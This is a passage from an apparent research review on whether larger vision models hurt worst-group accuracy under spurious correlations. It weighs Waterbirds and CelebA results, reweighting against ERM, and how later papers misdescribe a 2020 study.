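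The gains of ConvNeXt-V2 on CelebA may also come partly from the smaller dataset. The balancing method that worked best there was subsetting, which removes about 114,000 of the 138,503 images of people without blond hair. Removing majority images makes the core feature easier for a model to use even if the model's features don't improve, as with subsampling in the 2020 experiments.

The hypothesis also does not easily explain cases where larger models fail to improve. In the matched comparisons of image-text models, the larger network usually did better on ImageNet but, on average, slightly worse on CelebA's worst group. Class-balanced ResNets did not improve with size on CelebA either. Perhaps their encoding of hair colour did not become cleaner as they grew, but without a measurement of this, we can't tell whether it explains the result or the hypothesis fails.

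A stronger test would repeat the 2020 Waterbirds series with several frozen networks of different quality and reweight the groups each time. If the hypothesis is right, widening the classifier should do less harm as the core feature becomes easier to decode. In the calculation, the harm shrinks from 63 points at σ_core = 1 to 8 points at σ_core = 0.5.

### Encoding, reliance and decision thresholds

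Almost every series in the comparison table reports worst-group error or accuracy with the model's own last layer, which reflects how far the classifier relies on the spurious feature. Only the results of Izmailov and colleagues measure how well the network encodes the core feature. The difference between these two measures therefore can't explain why the trend of Sagawa and colleagues differs from that of Pham and colleagues.

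It helps explain how a large model can fail while still encoding the core feature, as the 2020 Waterbirds models did. Without retraining the last layers of the wide CelebA networks, we can't know whether they failed in the same way.

Menon and colleagues argue that large models need not fail on rare groups. They report that overparameterization can improve both average and worst-case performance with a retrained last layer or a different decision threshold.

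If moving the threshold is enough, the original classifier already ranked most of the images correctly, but its threshold for predicting the rarer class was too high. For example, a wide CelebA network might give blond men higher scores for "blond" than people without blond hair but still label the men "not blond".

Worst-group error thus combines the effects of poor encoding, reliance on the spurious feature and a badly placed threshold. The covariance 𝒞 that Bombari and Mondelli use to measure reliance makes part of this relationship precise. They scale the true labels to have mean 0 and variance 1, and scale the model's outputs in the same way for inputs whose core part x̃ and spurious part *s* are independent. If *f* is the model and *f*\* gives the true labels, the squared error on such inputs satisfies

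$$\mathbb E\big[(f(\tilde x,s)-f^*(\tilde x))^2\big]\;\ge\;2-2\sqrt{1-\mathcal C^2}.$$

With 𝒞 = 0.6, the error is at least 0.4, compared with 2 for outputs unrelated to the label. With 𝒞 = 0, the lower limit is zero, but the error can still be large if the model encodes the core feature badly. Strong reliance therefore guarantees some error once the correlation is gone, but a high error does not prove reliance.

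### How later papers describe the 2020 experiments

Some of the apparent conflict comes from descriptions that omit or misstate the training objective. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that greater width reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA under group reweighting, not ERM. They widened a ResNet-10 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, they used a ResNet-18 only as a frozen feature extractor and increased the number of random features. In their review of earlier work, LaBonte and colleagues write that the 2020 study used ResNet-18 architectures on both datasets and found the harm under class-imbalanced ERM.

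The mistake about the objective, that the 2020 models were trained with class-imbalanced ERM, is more serious than the one about the architecture. Sagawa and colleagues observed the harm while using group reweighting, which also balances the classes. A lack of class-balancing in the 2020 models therefore can't explain the opposite trends, even though LaBonte and colleagues found that balancing the classes often makes scale more beneficial.

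The mistaken description also hides the agreement between the 2020 result and the collapse that LaBonte and colleagues observed with upweighting.

Elsewhere, LaBonte and colleagues describe the earlier designs more accurately, as linear classifiers on pretrained features or small models trained from scratch. They also say that research on overparameterization and group robustness has often reached conflicting conclusions, citing the 2020 study and theoretical work on covariate shift, in which the input distribution changes between training and test. The theoretical work concerns a different kind of change in the data, so its conclusions can differ from those of the 2020 study without contradicting them.

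Maity and colleagues also make the disagreement look sharper than it is. They describe the 2020 finding that increasing model size can harm minority groups, then Pham and colleagues' finding that it does no harm "across all settings". They don't mention that the first finding concerns reweighted models and the second concerns models trained with ERM. A reader could easily conclude that the more extensive experiments had overturned the earlier ones.

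The 2020 paper's finding can be read as applying to models trained with or without reweighting. The paper's title does not mention reweighting, and its discussion says that "overparameterization hurts worst-group error on real datasets that contain spurious correlations". The caption of its first figure limits the finding to reweighted models and adds that models trained without reweighting do poorly regardless of size.
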